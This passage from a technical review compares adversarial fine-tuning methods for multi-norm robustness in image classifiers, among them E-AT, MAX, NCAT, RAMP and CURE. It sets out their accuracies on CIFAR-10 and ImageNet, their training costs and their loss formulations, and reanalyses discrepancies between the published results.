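The L1 attack needs more steps on ImageNet because each step changes only some of an image's 150,528 numbers, and the attack must find the ones that matter while staying within both the L1 limit and the range of valid pixel values. On MNIST, Croce and Hein raised the number of L1 steps to 50 and cut the number of L∞ steps to five to save time.

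### Accuracy by number of epochs

Croce and Hein also varied the length of E-AT fine-tuning for two ResNet-18 networks, one trained against L∞ and one trained only on clean images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from one run at each length.

| Epochs | L∞ start: clean | L∞ | L1 | Union | Ordinary start: clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
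| 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 44.6 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

When fine-tuning starts from the L∞-trained classifier, union accuracy makes nearly all of its gain in the first three to five epochs. The rise from 41.2% at three epochs to 43.1% at five is probably exaggerated, because the three-epoch run scored below the 42.2% average of five runs of that length. Measured from that average, another twelve epochs add about one point, only slightly more than the standard deviation between runs (0.8). Each row is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the dip at seven epochs is most likely chance.

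Longer fine-tuning improves clean accuracy more, which rises in every row and ends above the starting model's. L1 accuracy also keeps rising, by 4.1 points between three and 15 epochs. L∞ accuracy levels off at about 45% after five epochs, which limits the union accuracy.

From the ordinary start, union accuracy is still improving after 15 epochs, but clean accuracy has almost stopped rising. More epochs might therefore close the gap in union accuracy, but would probably leave a gap of several points in clean accuracy.

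Croce and Hein compared one epoch with three for four other networks, again with single runs:

| Starting model | Clean, 1 epoch | Clean, 3 epochs | Union, 1 epoch | Union, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, L∞ | 84.8% | 86.2% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, L2 | 85.9% | 87.8% | 39.7% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L1 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 | 56.7% | 57.4% | 23.1% | 23.7% |

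Stopping after one epoch lowers the L∞-trained ResNet-50's union accuracy by only 0.6 points. The L1-trained ResNet-18 has to learn L∞ robustness almost from scratch, and stopping early lowers its union accuracy by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by 4.6. On ImageNet, two extra epochs add 0.6 points to union accuracy and 1.3 to L1 accuracy.

### Seconds per epoch

Croce and Hein timed the five methods on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The next table lists these times and the union accuracy each method reaches when trained from random weights, averaged over three runs. They trained the ResNet-18 for 80 epochs and the WideResNet-28-10 for 30.

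| Method | ResNet-18: s/epoch | 80 epochs | Union | WRN-28-10: s/epoch | 30 epochs | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 161 | 3.6 h | 40.4% | 925 | 7.7 h | 45.7% |
| AVG | 479 | 10.6 h | 40.1% | 2,771 | 23.1 h | 45.1% |
| MAX | 466 | 10.4 h | 44.0% | 2,479 | 20.7 h | 47.4% |
| MSD | 306 | 6.8 h | 43.9% | 1,554 | 13.0 h | 46.9% |
| E-AT | 160 | 3.6 h | 42.4% | 921 | 7.7 h | 46.4% |

On the ResNet-18, MAX takes 2.9 times as long as E-AT, and MSD takes 1.9 times as long. When training from scratch, MAX has 1.6 points higher union accuracy than E-AT on the ResNet-18, but 1.5 points lower clean accuracy. On the larger network, its union accuracy is one point higher. AVG is the slowest method and has the lowest union accuracy on both networks.

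The extra attacks are harder to justify in fine-tuning. After three epochs from the L∞-trained ResNet-18, MAX matched E-AT. MSD was 0.4 points ahead, at 42.6%, but took 918 seconds. E-AT can run for five epochs in 800 seconds, and the one run of that length reached 43.1%. These results give no reason to prefer MSD, though a single run isn't enough to show that E-AT is better for the same running time.

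Training time rises steeply with network size. An epoch of adversarial training on the WideResNet-70-16 takes around 6,100 seconds, or over 10,000 with the extra data. The three epochs that raised its union accuracy to 51.2% took more than eight hours. At the same speed, training from scratch for thirty epochs would take about three and a half days with E-AT and nine or ten days with MAX.

An ImageNet epoch takes about 6 hours for L∞ or L2, 20 hours for L1 and 13.5 hours for E-AT. From these figures one can work out how E-AT divided its batches. If p is the share that it attacked in L1, then

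$$6(1-p) + 20p = 13.5$$

and p is about 0.54. This fits the sampling rule, because after fine-tuning the networks are slightly less robust in L1 than in L∞. By the same arithmetic, SAT would take a little under 11 hours per epoch and MAX about 32. E-AT's two-point lead over SAT on ImageNet therefore costs about a quarter more time.

### Counting the starting model

Three epochs of E-AT on the ResNet-18 take 480 seconds, compared with 12,800 seconds for 80 epochs from scratch. If the starting model can be downloaded, fine-tuning reaches almost the same union accuracy in about 1/27 of the time. Training the starting model first adds 12,080 seconds (80 epochs of L∞ training at 151 seconds each).

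| Route | Fine-tuning only | With starting model | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, 3 epochs | 480 s | 12,560 s | 82.7% | 42.2% |
| E-AT, 5 epochs (one run) | 800 s | 12,880 s | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| E-AT, 15 epochs (one run) | 2,400 s | 14,480 s | 84.6% | 43.2% |
| E-AT from scratch | – | 12,800 s | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| MSD from scratch | – | 24,480 s | 81.1% | 43.9% |
| MAX from scratch | – | 37,280 s | 80.4% | 44.0% |

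When the time to train the starting model is included, three epochs of fine-tuning take only 240 seconds less than E-AT from scratch, a saving of about 2%. Beyond four and a half epochs, fine-tuning is slower, though it may still be the better choice. The 15-epoch run took 13% longer than E-AT from scratch and ended with 2.7 points more clean accuracy.

MAX is so slow that fine-tuning takes much less time, even when the starting model has to be trained first. Croce and Hein's 15-epoch run takes 14,480 seconds in total, compared with 37,280 for MAX from scratch. They point out that the run also nearly matches MAX's accuracy, but they give that accuracy as 43.3% in the text and 44.0% in their results table, so the gap is 0.8 percentage points rather than 0.1.

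Fine-tuning saves time again if one starting model is used for several versions. For example, if an operator wants one ResNet-18 for L1 attacks, one for L2 and one for the union, training a single L∞ network and fine-tuning three copies of it for three epochs each takes about 13,600 seconds, compared with about 40,600 seconds to train all three versions from scratch.

These ratios depend on the 80-epoch schedule, which may be longer than necessary. With a different learning-rate schedule, the WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch in 30 epochs, ten times the three epochs of fine-tuning.

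The starting model could also be trained in less time. *Ignition Phase* (2025) replaces the first 10 to 30 epochs of a 100-epoch adversarial run with ordinary training. On a ResNet-50, an ordinary epoch took 19 seconds and an epoch with a 20-step attack took 124, so the replacement cuts total time by 8% to 25%. The same change might also shorten E-AT from scratch, in which case the comparison between the two routes would hardly change.

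### Cheap training from scratch

*Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) criticizes E-AT for relying on a starting model already trained with computationally intensive attacks. The paper's alternative, NCAT, trains from random weights with one attack step per batch instead of ten.

Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. L1 training is especially prone to it. When Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with an ordinary single-step L1 attack, it finished with 89.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy in L1.

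NCAT prevents the collapse by combining a penalty with a gradual schedule. The network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \big\| f_\theta(\tilde X) - f_\theta(X) \big\|_*$$

X is a batch of clean images with labels Y, and X̃ is the attacked batch. The difference between the classifier's outputs on the two batches is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of that matrix's singular values, so the penalty is small when the attack barely changes the outputs. The weight λ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

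The schedule raises the perturbation radius steadily from zero to full size and keeps it there for the last few epochs. Both the schedule and the penalty are necessary for L1. Robust accuracy in L1 was 1.2% with the penalty alone and 55.5% with both.

For the union, NCAT attacks half of the batches in L1 and half in L∞. Like E-AT, it skips L2. This fixed alternation reached 42.5% union accuracy, compared with 40.4% for a variant that attacked every batch in all three norms and 39.2% for one that chose the norm from validation results. Choosing the norm this way also takes more computation than the fixed alternation, because it needs attacks on a validation set.

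| Network | Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | NCAT | 80.3% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-18 | NCAT+ | 77.5% | 46.1% | 65.7% | 48.4% | 43.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | NCAT | 81.5% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% |

NCAT+ is the same method with a larger λ. It comes within 0.3 points of MAX's union accuracy but loses 2.9 points of clean accuracy. Five NCAT runs on the ResNet-18 averaged 42.45% with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the method is at least as repeatable as E-AT. On the larger network, NCAT scores 1.8 points lower than E-AT.

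Sriramanan and colleagues measure training compute in attack steps: 1 for NCAT, 10 for E-AT, 30 for MAX and 50 for MSD. This exaggerates NCAT's speed advantage. The 50 steps come from the original MSD experiments, but the accuracy listed with them comes from Croce and Hein's version, which uses 10. The count also leaves out weight updates. NCAT's loss uses the network's outputs on both clean and attacked images, so each batch takes about three forward and three backward passes, compared with eleven of each for a 10-step attack.

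NCAT's 100 epochs on the ResNet-18 therefore require about as much computation as 300 ordinary epochs. E-AT from scratch requires as much as 880, and three epochs of fine-tuning as much as 33. Sriramanan and colleagues report no running times, but NCAT would take roughly 4,400 seconds at the speed of Croce and Hein's V100.

If this estimate is roughly right, NCAT is the better choice for someone who has no robust ResNet-18 to start from. It would need about a third as much compute as E-AT from scratch, with the same union accuracy and about 1.5 points less clean accuracy. Ordinary training followed by 15 epochs of E-AT would need about as much compute as NCAT, but its union accuracy is 2.5 points lower and its clean accuracy more than four points lower. If a robust model is already available, fine-tuning it needs only about a ninth as much compute as NCAT.

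NCAT may need more tuning on other datasets. *SORA* (2026) tests the earlier single-step L∞ method from which NCAT takes its penalty, and reports that training collapsed on datasets with more classes until λ was lowered from 4 to 1. Having more classes doesn't rule out NCAT, however, since Sriramanan and colleagues trained an NCAT network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 63.9% clean accuracy and 41.5% union accuracy.

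### Cheaper attacks and fewer trainable weights

Since the attack takes up most of each training step, fine-tuning with a single-step attack should be several times faster. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a Swin transformer already robust to L∞ attacks on new datasets. The single-step attack was four times faster than a seven-step one, but robust accuracy was on average 0.4 points lower at a radius of 4/255 and 1.4 points lower at 8/255.

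Single-step fine-tuning didn't cause catastrophic overfitting at either radius, although a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with single-step attacks at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness. Starting from a robust model seems to protect against this collapse, but only to a degree. At 16/255, fine-tuning all the weights with single-step attacks ended 10 points behind doing so with multi-step attacks.

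This makes single-step E-AT worth trying, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhao and Bagchi used only L∞ attacks, the easy case for single-step training, and tested with ten-step PGD, a fairly weak attack. L1 attacks would be a better test, and single-step training against them might need something like NCAT's penalty and growing radius, even when starting from a robust model.

Another way to economize is to update only some of the weights. This saves surprisingly little time. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned the Swin transformer for 40 epochs on an A100 GPU:

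| Weights updated | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26 h | 13.50 h |
| Last layer only | 0.71 h | 11.98 h |

Freezing everything except the last layer cuts ordinary fine-tuning time by two thirds, but adversarial fine-tuning time by only 11%. The attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, so every attack step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

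*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) found the same with a more selective method, SAFT. It runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then updates only the top 5% of the weights it searches. Wang, Ding and Wang compared SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. All three methods started from an ordinarily trained vision transformer and fine-tuned it against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, using a single RTX 4090 GPU. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

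| Method | Time for 40 epochs | Peak memory | Clean | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.86 h | 6.55 GiB | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| LoRA | 7.08 h | 6.13 GiB | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| SAFT | 4.84 h | 5.58 GiB | 82.6% | 41.6% |

SAFT uses 15% less memory than full fine-tuning and matches its robust accuracy on this network, but falls two to three points short on two others. It takes just as long because it computes every gradient and then discards most of them. LoRA is slower than both, probably because its extra matrices add computation to every attack step.

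The SAFT time is extrapolated from the time per step and excludes the epoch that selects the weights. With that epoch, SAFT takes about 4.96 hours, slightly longer than updating all the weights. The extra epoch adds little to a 40-epoch run, but it would lengthen a three-epoch E-AT run by a third. The selected weights would also have to suit both L1 and L∞. SAFT's selection was fairly stable across four attacks, but all were L∞ attacks.

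## Keeping more of the original robustness

Single-step attacks and partial weight updates are meant to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning. They don't address the main side effect of fine-tuning: a network learning to resist L1 attacks loses some of its L∞ robustness. Most of the loss happens early. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-trained ResNet-50 with E-AT for one epoch on CIFAR-10, its L∞ accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.6%. A three-epoch run ended only 0.6 points lower.

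Jiang and Singh saw the same early drop in an L∞-trained ResNet-18, both with E-AT and with L1 attacks alone, and designed RAMP to limit it. They report that after one epoch, RAMP preserves 14% more union robustness on the training images than E-AT and 28% more than L1 training. On test images, after the usual three epochs, RAMP's union accuracy is only 0.7 points higher than E-AT's.

### RAMP's loss, step by step

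For an L∞-trained network, one fine-tuning step runs as follows:

1. Attack the batch in L∞ with APGD and record the probability that the network gives each class. Call these probabilities p^∞.
2. Attack the same clean images in L1 and record the probabilities p^1.
3. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. Call this set γ and its size n_c.
4. For the images in γ, compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal.
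5. For every image in the batch, take whichever attacked copy has the higher loss, and average these losses.
6. Update the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two results.

In symbols, with j running over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\sum_j p^{\infty}_{ij}\,\log\frac{p^{\infty}_{ij}}{p^{1}_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{max} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

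Take a batch of two images and three classes, where the first class is correct for both. Under the L∞ attack, the network gives image A the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it is still right. Under the L1 attack, it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so it is wrong. The KL term for A is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.21$$

Suppose the network gives the correct class of image B a probability of 0.2 under L∞, where it misclassifies the image, and 0.4 under L1. B is then outside γ and adds nothing to the KL term. Both images still count towards the worst-case loss, with −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for A and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for B, an average of 1.41. With λ at 0.5, the total is about 1.51, including 0.10 from the KL term.

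If later updates change A's probabilities under L1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its KL term falls to 0.02 and its worst-case loss falls to 0.69. Minimizing either term therefore leads to similar updates on an image like A.

Neither the KL term nor the worst-case loss uses the starting model. Membership in γ depends on the current network, so an image that loses its L∞ robustness during fine-tuning drops out of the KL term, and only the worst-case loss can make it robust again.

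Jiang and Singh tried values of λ from 0.1 to 5 in fine-tuning and found that clean accuracy falls as λ grows. They chose 0.5 for fine-tuning and 2 for training from scratch. The exact value matters little on the ResNet-18, where raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 changed union accuracy from 42.9% to 43.1% and clean accuracy from 81.5% to 81.1%. Replacing KL with another penalty also makes little difference. With λ at 1.5, a squared-error penalty gave 43.5% union accuracy and 80.4% clean accuracy, and a cosine-similarity penalty gave 42.9% and 81.6%.

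### Which two norms to pair

RAMP uses attacks in only two norms. To choose them, Jiang and Singh propose comparing the volumes of the three norm balls and taking the norms with the two largest. For the usual CIFAR-10 radii, they select L∞ and L1.

The standard volume formulas don't give that answer. A cube with the same volume as the L∞ ball has sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the L2 ball and 0.021 for the L1 ball. The rule would therefore pick L∞ and L2, as it would at the ImageNet radii.

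L∞ and L1 are still a sensible pair of norms. An L∞-trained network is least robust in L1, and by the convex hull argument behind E-AT, separate L2 attacks probably add little at these radii. For other radii, it seems safer to measure the starting model's robustness in each norm than to rely on the volumes of the norm balls.

### Gradient projection

The full RAMP framework has a second component, gradient projection, which brings some ordinary training on clean images into adversarial training. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares how the weights of each layer changed. Let g_n be the change in a layer from clean training and g_a the change from adversarial training. The layer's new weights are

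$$\theta + \beta\,\max\big(0, \cos(g_n, g_a)\big)\, g_n + (1-\beta)\, g_a$$

Gradient projection discards the clean change if the two changes point in unrelated or opposite directions. The weight β is 0.5. When Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch against L∞ alone, gradient projection raised L∞ accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. It added about six seconds to a 78-second epoch.

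The fine-tuning runs don't appear to use it. Jiang and Singh's fine-tuning algorithm contains only the loss above, and they give a value of β only for training from scratch.

### How much the KL term adds

Without the KL term, RAMP would be MAX with two norms instead of three, so MAX is the most informative comparison. The table gives mean percentages over five seeds after fine-tuning the L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs.

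| Method | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.7 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 ± 0.6 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
| RAMP, λ = 0.5 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.9 ± 0.2 |

RAMP keeps more of the original robustness than E-AT, losing 2.6 points of L∞ accuracy compared with 3.8. But MAX loses only 2.9, so most of the improvement over E-AT seems to come from training on the worst attack for each image, with the KL term adding a little more. The comparison slightly disadvantages RAMP, because Jiang and Singh ran the full AutoAttack on it but copied the other results from Croce and Hein, who used only the two APGD attacks.

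RAMP's lead over MAX is smaller still in their fine-tuning runs at changed radii, at 0.1 and 0.3 points of union accuracy. It also depends on the starting model:

| Original norm | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| L1 | 40.3% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| L2 | 39.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% |

When starting from the L1-trained network, Jiang and Singh reversed the roles and pulled the L∞ predictions towards the L1 ones. L1 accuracy still fell from 60.3% to 48.1%, whereas under E-AT it fell only to 55.3%. RAMP reached higher L∞ accuracy than E-AT (42.6% compared with 40.5%), and L∞ accuracy limits union accuracy.

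### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned five larger L∞-trained networks with both E-AT and RAMP, and tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each entry gives the E-AT result and then the RAMP result, in per cent. An asterisk again marks extra training images. (The WRN-34-20 row has no label in the paper, but it is the only remaining network on its list.)

| Network | L∞ at start | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
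|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16* (Gowal) | 65.6 | 89.6 / 90.6 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 76.7 / 74.6 | 58.0 / 57.9 | 51.6 / 53.3 |
| WRN-34-20 (Gowal) | 56.6 | 87.8 / 87.1 | 49.0 / 49.7 | 71.6 / 70.8 | 49.8 / 50.4 | 45.1 / 46.9 |
| WRN-28-10* (Carmon) | 59.1 | 89.3 / 89.2 | 51.8 / 55.9 | 74.6 / 74.7 | 53.3 / 55.7 | 47.9 / 52.7 |
| WRN-28-10* (Gowal) | 62.9 | 89.8 / 89.4 | 54.4 / 55.9 | 76.1 / 74.7 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 50.5 / 52.9 |
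| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 50.9 | 85.3 / 84.3 | 46.5 / 47.0 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 45.3 / 46.5 | 41.6 / 43.3 |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy on all five. Its 1.7-point advantage on the WideResNet-70-16 has almost nothing to do with keeping L∞ robustness, because both methods lose about 11 points of it. Their L1 accuracies are also within 0.1 points of each other.

A formula in a later paper on certified training helps to explain how this can happen. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, split the union error into two parts:

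$$\text{union error} = \text{error in the weakest norm} + \text{share of images that withstand that norm but fail in another}$$

For the WideResNet-70-16, where L∞ is the weakest norm, this is 45.6 + 2.8 = 48.4% with E-AT and 45.3 + 1.4 = 46.7% with RAMP. RAMP halves the second term, which means that the network resists L∞ and L1 attacks on more of the same images. The KL term is meant to achieve this, but the worst-case loss also encourages it, and the two effects can't be separated here. Jiang and Singh timed MAX on all of these networks but report no accuracy for it.

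The Carmon network has the largest gain, 4.8 points, and is the only one where RAMP clearly keeps much more L∞ accuracy. I would treat that row with some caution because its RAMP figures for L∞ and L2 are identical to those of the Gowal WideResNet-28-10, which started with 3.8 points more L∞ accuracy. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Jiang and Singh also say that RAMP helps larger networks more, but the largest network gains no more than the ResNet-50.

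### On ImageNet, the gain comes from L1

| Network | L∞ at start | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 68.4 / 66.0 | 38.1 / 35.7 | 51.8 / 50.2 | 23.8 / 30.0 | 23.4 / 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29.8 | 58.2 / 55.6 | 26.9 / 25.1 | 39.5 / 38.3 | 18.8 / 22.4 | 17.8 / 20.9 |

After one epoch on ImageNet, RAMP's union accuracy is higher than E-AT's by 5.7 points for XCiT-S and 3.1 points for the ResNet-50. The whole gain comes from L1, the norm that limits union accuracy at these radii. However, RAMP keeps less of the original robustness than E-AT on ImageNet. XCiT-S loses 6.0 points of L∞ accuracy with RAMP and 3.6 with E-AT, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower with RAMP than with E-AT.

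The most likely reason is that RAMP trains more on L1. It runs an L1 attack on every batch, and the worst-case loss uses the L1 copy whenever that copy has the higher loss, which should be most of the time on a dataset where L1 is the hardest norm. E-AT attacks only about half of its batches in L1. The KL term also contributes by moving the L1 predictions towards the L∞ ones. This is a good trade for someone who wants high union accuracy, but it doesn't preserve the original robustness.

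### Why the E-AT results differ between the two papers

Jiang and Singh compare RAMP with their own reruns of E-AT, and some of the rerun results are well below those Croce and Hein first reported. Each entry in this table gives the originally reported result and then the rerun result, in per cent.

| Network | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16* | 54.3 / 54.4 | 58.3 / 58.0 | 51.2 / 51.6 |
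| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 49.3 / 49.0 | 51.2 / 49.8 | 46.2 / 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10* (Carmon) | 52.6 / 51.8 | 54.0 / 53.3 | 48.7 / 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10* (Gowal) | 53.9 / 54.4 | 56.9 / 56.0 | 50.1 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 46.0 / 46.5 | 49.2 / 45.3 | 43.4 / 41.6 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 36.4 / 38.1 | 28.4 / 23.8 | 26.7 / 23.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 27.3 / 26.9 | 24.0 / 18.8 | 21.7 / 17.8 |

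The results for the four WideResNets agree well. The other three networks have about the same L∞ accuracy as before or higher, but their L1 accuracy is four to five points lower.

Attack strength is one possible explanation, since the reruns used the full AutoAttack. A stronger attack can lower a result but can't raise it, so it doesn't explain why XCiT-S gained 1.7 points in L∞. It could explain the L1 column only if the two extra attacks were far more effective in L1 than in L∞ on these three networks and no others. That seems unlikely, as Croce and Hein had found the two APGD attacks sufficient for adversarially trained networks.

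The number of test images doesn't explain it either. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and don't state the number for ImageNet. Even with only 1,000, the standard error of an L1 accuracy near 24% would be about 1.4 points, and the ResNet-50's gap is 5.2 points. An unusually easy sample should also have raised the clean and L∞ accuracies in the first reports, but it didn't.

Different training settings are the most likely explanation. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned XCiT-S with a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of Croce and Hein's. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.01 for every network except the ResNet-18, whereas Croce and Hein's smaller networks did best with 0.05. A network whose weights move less from their L∞-trained values should keep more L∞ robustness and gain less L1 robustness, as happened in both cases.

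The ImageNet ResNet-50 fits less well. Its learning rate was half of Croce and Hein's, but its batches held 64 images instead of 256, so it received four times as many updates. It should therefore have moved further from its starting weights, yet it also gained less L1 robustness. Running only the two APGD attacks on the retrained networks would at least show how much of the gap comes from the test.

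RAMP's advantage on XCiT-S shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4 when compared with the first reported E-AT results, and on the ImageNet ResNet-50 it becomes a deficit of 0.8 points. When training a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch, Jiang and Singh's best RAMP run reached 45.8%, which is above the 44.0% from their own E-AT run but below the 46.4% that Croce and Hein had reported for E-AT. The comparisons within Jiang and Singh's paper are fair in that both methods used similar settings, but those settings may suit E-AT poorly.

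### Running time

RAMP runs two attacks per batch, so an epoch takes about twice as long as one of E-AT. Jiang and Singh measured these times, in seconds per epoch, on a single A100 GPU:

| Network | E-AT | RAMP | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78 | 157 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 188 | 388 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 1,094 | 2,264 | 2,986 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16* | 3,486 | 7,258 | 10,330 |
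| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15,656 | 35,038 | 41,689 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 38,003 | 81,279 | 101,646 |

Three epochs on the WideResNet-70-16 take about six hours with RAMP and three hours with E-AT. One epoch on XCiT-S takes nearly 23 hours with RAMP and 10.5 hours with E-AT.

A fair comparison should give E-AT twice as many epochs as RAMP. On the ResNet-18, this removes RAMP's advantage in the shortest runs. RAMP reaches 42.9% after three epochs, which is about the average of E-AT's results after five and seven epochs. However, RAMP keeps improving for longer.

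| Epochs | E-AT: clean | E-AT: union | RAMP: clean | RAMP: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 43.6% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 42.6% | 82.1% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 84.0% | 42.8% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| 15 | 84.6% | 43.2% | 83.0% | 44.9% |

Five epochs of RAMP take as long as ten of E-AT and give 0.8 points more union accuracy, but 2.3 points less clean accuracy. For a small network, the choice depends mostly on how much clean accuracy matters. On ImageNet, extra epochs of E-AT probably wouldn't close the gap for XCiT-S, since tripling the length of fine-tuning improved Croce and Hein's L2-trained ResNet-50 by only 0.6 points.

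Ten epochs of RAMP fine-tuning also match RAMP from scratch, which reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy in 80 epochs with λ at 5. Training from scratch takes about 12,600 seconds at these speeds. Ten epochs of fine-tuning take 1,570 seconds, or about 7,800 including the 80 epochs of L∞ training that produce the starting model. Even with the starting model included, RAMP fine-tuning saves more than a third of the training time, while E-AT fine-tuning saves almost none. RAMP saves this time because the long first stage needs only one attack per batch.

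### Fine-tuning with provable guarantees

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which a verification program proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the label. Jiang, Cheung and Singh applied RAMP's idea to certified robustness in a framework called CURE, which includes the first method for fine-tuning a certified network to several norms.

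CURE builds on interval bound propagation. Instead of one image, the program feeds the network a range of values for each pixel number and computes the range that each layer's outputs can take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class, $\underline{o}_y$, is above the highest possible score $\overline{o}_i$ of every other class, the image is certified. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{IBP} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\Big)$$

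The ranges widen from layer to layer, which makes the bounds loose. CURE therefore follows an earlier method, SABR, which finds an adversarial example inside a slightly smaller ball and then propagates only a small box around it. This makes training less pessimistic. A separate verifier checks the finished network.

CURE's fine-tuning loss has the same structure as RAMP's. It takes the larger of the L2 and L∞ losses and adds a KL term, with weight 2, that makes the gaps between score bounds similar under the two norms. The KL term again covers only images that the current network already certifies under one of the norms. Jiang and colleagues don't train on L1, because L1 bounds are looser and the tools less mature, but they include it in the test.

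They fine-tuned L∞-certified networks for a fifth as many epochs as CURE takes from scratch. The table gives clean accuracy and certified union accuracy.

| Dataset | Starting model | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 38.5% | 98.5% / 63.2% | 98.0% / 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% / 3.5% | 40.2% / 29.3% | 49.5% / 26.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 28.3% / 12.9% | 28.1% / 16.6% | 29.7% / 22.4% |

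On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning beats training from scratch by three points of certified union accuracy, but clean accuracy drops to 40.2%. The abstract's 25.8% for CIFAR-10 is the gain over the starting model, although the wording suggests a final accuracy. On the other two datasets, training from scratch is clearly better. Fine-tuning gains only 3.7 points on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

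These numbers are not comparable to RAMP's. The CIFAR-10 radii for L∞ and L2 are the usual ones, but the L1 radius is 1 instead of 12. The networks also have only seven layers, and the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies nearly half of the clean images even before fine-tuning.

CURE includes the ablation that RAMP's fine-tuning lacks. When Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the worst-case loss alone, certified union accuracy was 16.8%. Adding the KL term raised it to 23.6%. The gain came from L2 accuracy, which rose from 19.5% to 25.4%, while L∞ accuracy barely changed (33.9% and 33.8%). Gradient projection brought union accuracy to 26.3%. The KL term therefore makes a substantial difference, at least in certified training.

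### The best union accuracy so far

At the standard radii, RAMP reaches 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, higher than E-AT, MAX, MSD, NCAT and model soups. Both results date from 2024, and it is hard to tell whether they are still the best because newer papers tend to use other datasets or radii.

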